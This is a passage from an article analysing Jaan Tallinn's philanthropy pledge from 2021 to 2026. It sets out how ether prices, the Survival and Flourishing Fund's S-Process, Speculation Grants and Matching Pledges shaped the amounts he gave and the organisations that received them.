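The totals for 2022 and 2023 include some operating costs that the 2024 total does not. Tallinn (2023) reported $22.9 million for 2022 after subtracting administrative costs, and Tallinn (2024) reported $43.2 million for 2023 after subtracting administration and software development. The $51 million that Tallinn (2025) reported for 2024 already excludes $2.0 million of such costs. Using the lower figures for 2022 and 2023 changes the ratios only slightly, to 1.15 and 1.82.

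The later posts also lack the 2021 post's warning about re-granting, although SFF's lists for those years include some re-granting organisations. The Long-Term Future Fund, for example, got $692,000 in the second round of 2023. These sums are too small to put the pledge in doubt. Counting 2020, Tallinn gave about $143 million over the five years, against minimums totalling about $102 million. Nearly half of the excess came in 2023.

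### How much the price of ether explains

The price might have affected his giving by raising the minimum, by making him richer, or by leading him to make particular grants he would not otherwise have made. The evidence is much stronger for some of these effects than for others.

Under the pledge, cryptocurrency prices set the minimum Tallinn had to give each year, but that minimum seldom required him to give more than he had the year before. It did in 2021, when repeating his 2020 total of $4.3 million would have left him $10 million short. He could have kept the pledge in 2022 by repeating his 2021 total, and in 2024 by repeating his 2023 total. In 2023 he needed to give less than $1 million more than in 2022, and he gave about $20 million more.

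The pledge may have mattered more in stopping Tallinn from cutting back. If his giving had returned to $23 million in 2024, it would have been $19 million below the pledge's minimum for that year.

The minimum rose by 38 percent in 2022, even though ether lost nearly three quarters of its value between the end of 2021 and its 2022 low. It rose because it was based on each year's lowest price, and the 2021 low came before most of the boom.

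Ether very likely made Tallinn richer too. Kahn had reported that Tallinn kept most of his personal wealth in cryptocurrency, and ether's lowest price in 2023 was about eleven times its low in March 2020. This helps to explain how he could afford to give $44 million in 2023, but not why he doubled his giving that year, when ether was still far below its 2021 peak. Ether stayed below $2,500 throughout 2023, so $44 million was worth more than 17,600 ether. That is over twice the roughly 7,800 ether that his 2021 giving was worth at that year's average price.

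Tallinn also invested in the AI company Anthropic in 2021. The stake made him a billionaire, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). But he could only use shares in a private company to fund grants by selling some or borrowing against them, so the stake may not have financed any of his giving under the pledge.

My best guess for 2023 would be that he saw more that he wanted to fund, and saw it as more urgent.

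The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had expected to distribute $10 million in the first round of 2023 but distributed $21 million, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The size of the difference suggests that the amount depended more on the applications than on a budget fixed in advance. The largest grant, $3.2 million, went to a team at the Alignment Research Center that tested AI models for dangerous abilities. When a reader asked about priorities under Tallinn's post on the 2023 results, he replied that the first should be to "(quickly!) slow down the extinction race".

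There is hardly any evidence that cryptocurrency prices caused particular grants. A larger budget lets the S-Process fund more applicants and make larger grants, but the published lists don't show which grants would have disappeared with less money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has published only what more money could support. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) recommends grants beyond those Tallinn funded to other donors.

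### New ways to give the money away

In April 2022 Tallinn said that the S-Process alone could not handle the sums that a high ether price would require. SFF's two rounds that year distributed about $18.1 million, which would have fallen short of even the reduced minimum. By then he had begun to spread the decisions among more people.

Scott Aaronson (2022) announced in January, in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!*, that Tallinn had invited him and others to join SFF's new Speculation Grants programme. Aaronson, a computer scientist with a widely read blog, had $200,000 to direct to charities and gave his readers a week to suggest some. He would commit money to those he liked if they also applied to SFF and no other "Speculator" funded them first. He planned to avoid AI risk, which he thought others at SFF covered well, and was more interested in gifted children, endangered species,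 climate change and pandemics.

A Speculation Grant works as an advance on the S-Process's later recommendation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) explained that a charity received the difference if the recommendation was larger than the grant, and kept the grant but got nothing more if it was smaller. The Language Model Safety Fund had a Speculation Grant of $340,000 and a recommendation of $582,000, so it was due another $242,000. AddisCoder, which teaches programming to Ethiopian school students, received $30,000 from a Speculator, but the S-Process recommended only $5,000. AddisCoder fits Aaronson's interests well, though the list does not name the Speculator.

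These grants later became a way to screen applicants. For the 2026 rounds, applicants needed one to be sure of consideration, and the *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* reports that over 95 percent of previously evaluated applications had received one. This partly protects Recommenders from the enormous lists they had complained about, but it also means that a Speculator's quick judgment can decide whether Recommenders see an application.

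Tallinn also used channels outside the S-Process. The $21.3 million that SFF announced for the second round of 2023 included $9.6 million through a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, which SFF added at his request. In 2024 SFF set up an Initiative Committee to make grants without waiting for applications. Its list for that year has 28 grants from Tallinn, worth $16.6 million. The largest was $4 million to Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, for work on safe AI. The committee also gave Mowshowitz $200,000 as an "unconditional gift".

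Mowshowitz had thought the 2021 round had too much money for the projects on offer, but by 2025 Tallinn was describing SFF's funds as "ridiculously contested". SFF introduced Matching Pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money from other donors. He hoped they would encourage applicants to look for money elsewhere.

### The unreported project of 2021

In his yearly posts for 2022, 2023 and 2024, Tallinn neither named the large project he had left out of his 2021 total nor mentioned adding its cost to a later year. His stated reason for adding it later had also weakened, because he had expected to need the project if ether kept its price, and ether had crashed.

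He could still have included it in one of the totals without saying so. The 2023 total leaves little room for it, since the grants that SFF announced from him come to about $41 million of the $44 million. The 2024 total leaves more room. SFF's main round, its round for secure AI hardware and the Initiative Committee account for about $39 million of the $51 million, but grants outside SFF or differences in payment dates could easily explain the remaining $12 million.

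### Giving after the pledge

Tallinn announced the end of the pledge in April 2025 and wrote that "of course my philanthropy continues". He had already made more than $4 million of endpoint grants in the first quarter and promised at least $10 million to SFF's 2025 round. A reader asked whether he had a plan for spending the rest, given how soon he thought powerful AI might arrive. He had no plan and was unsure of the timing, and he wrote that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it was not obvious what to spend it on.

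As of early December 2026, he seems not to have published an overview for 2025 or a new pledge. That leaves no 2025 total to compare with earlier years and no minimum for charities to count on, so SFF's rounds are the best available guide to his giving.

The 2025 round far exceeded the $10 million Tallinn had promised. He was the only Funder, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)'s *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.3 million in recommendations. About $9.7 million of that was in Matching Pledges, so he may have paid out less. Three Recommenders on a "Freedom Track", including Mowshowitz, directed $14.0 million, although SFF had estimated $2 million to $4 million for their track. SFF also added a simulated Recommender, which used the average of everyone's value functions and directed $3.6 million. This addition gave applicants with broad but moderate support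 a better chance than they had in 2021.

The main round of 2026 was much larger again. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects $63.64 million to be distributed in association with it, more than twice the top of its $14 million to $28 million estimate. Much of that money comes from a second donor, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The listed amounts add up to about $29.0 million from Moskovitz and $34.1 million from Tallinn, including $9.0 million in Matching Pledges. Tallinn's contribution was almost the same as in 2025, so Moskovitz's accounts for nearly all of the growth.

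SFF also planned three smaller rounds for 2026, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with an estimated total of $6 million to $12 million. Separately, Tallinn promised at least $5 million towards a prize for getting leading AI companies to inspect one another's security before they deploy new models. He also offered to add one dollar for every two from other funders, up to another $5 million.

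Many recipients from 2021 still appear on the 2026 list. They include five of the six largest:

| Recipient | Tallinn, 2021 | Tallinn, 2026 | Of which Matching Pledges | Moskovitz, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience (formerly Alpenglow) | $1,898,000 | $1,079,000 | $650,000 | $3,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure (with LessWrong in 2021) | $1,435,000 | $671,000 | $493,000 | $3,011,000 |
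| Center on Long-Term Risk | $1,218,000 | $207,000 | none | $155,000 |
| Center for Applied Rationality | $1,207,000 | $5,000 | none | none |
| ALLFED | $1,154,000 | $111,000 | $92,000 | $562,000 |

All five got less from Tallinn than in 2021, but that doesn't always mean he or the Recommenders had lost interest. In the S-Process, a grant from one donor lowers the value of the next dollar from another. Lightcone received so much from Moskovitz that its total nearly doubled from 2021, even with another donor's $500,000 included in the 2021 figure. No such grant explains why the Center for Applied Rationality's funding from the round fell almost to zero.

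Both lists also included the Centre for the Governance of AI, the AI Objectives Institute, the Topos Institute, AI Impacts and AI Safety Camp. They also included the Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research, which houses people while they study or work on such problems. Tallinn's funding for it grew from $61,000 to $885,000, including Matching Pledges.

In 2026 he committed the most to Oath Technologies, the AI testing organisation METR, Atlas Computing and the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop. None of the four was on the 2021 lists. He also gave $1.0 million to PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. In December 2026 Tallinn called for a moratorium on such development, according to International Business Times' *Control AI Or Risk 'Extinction In The Next Few Years'* (2026).
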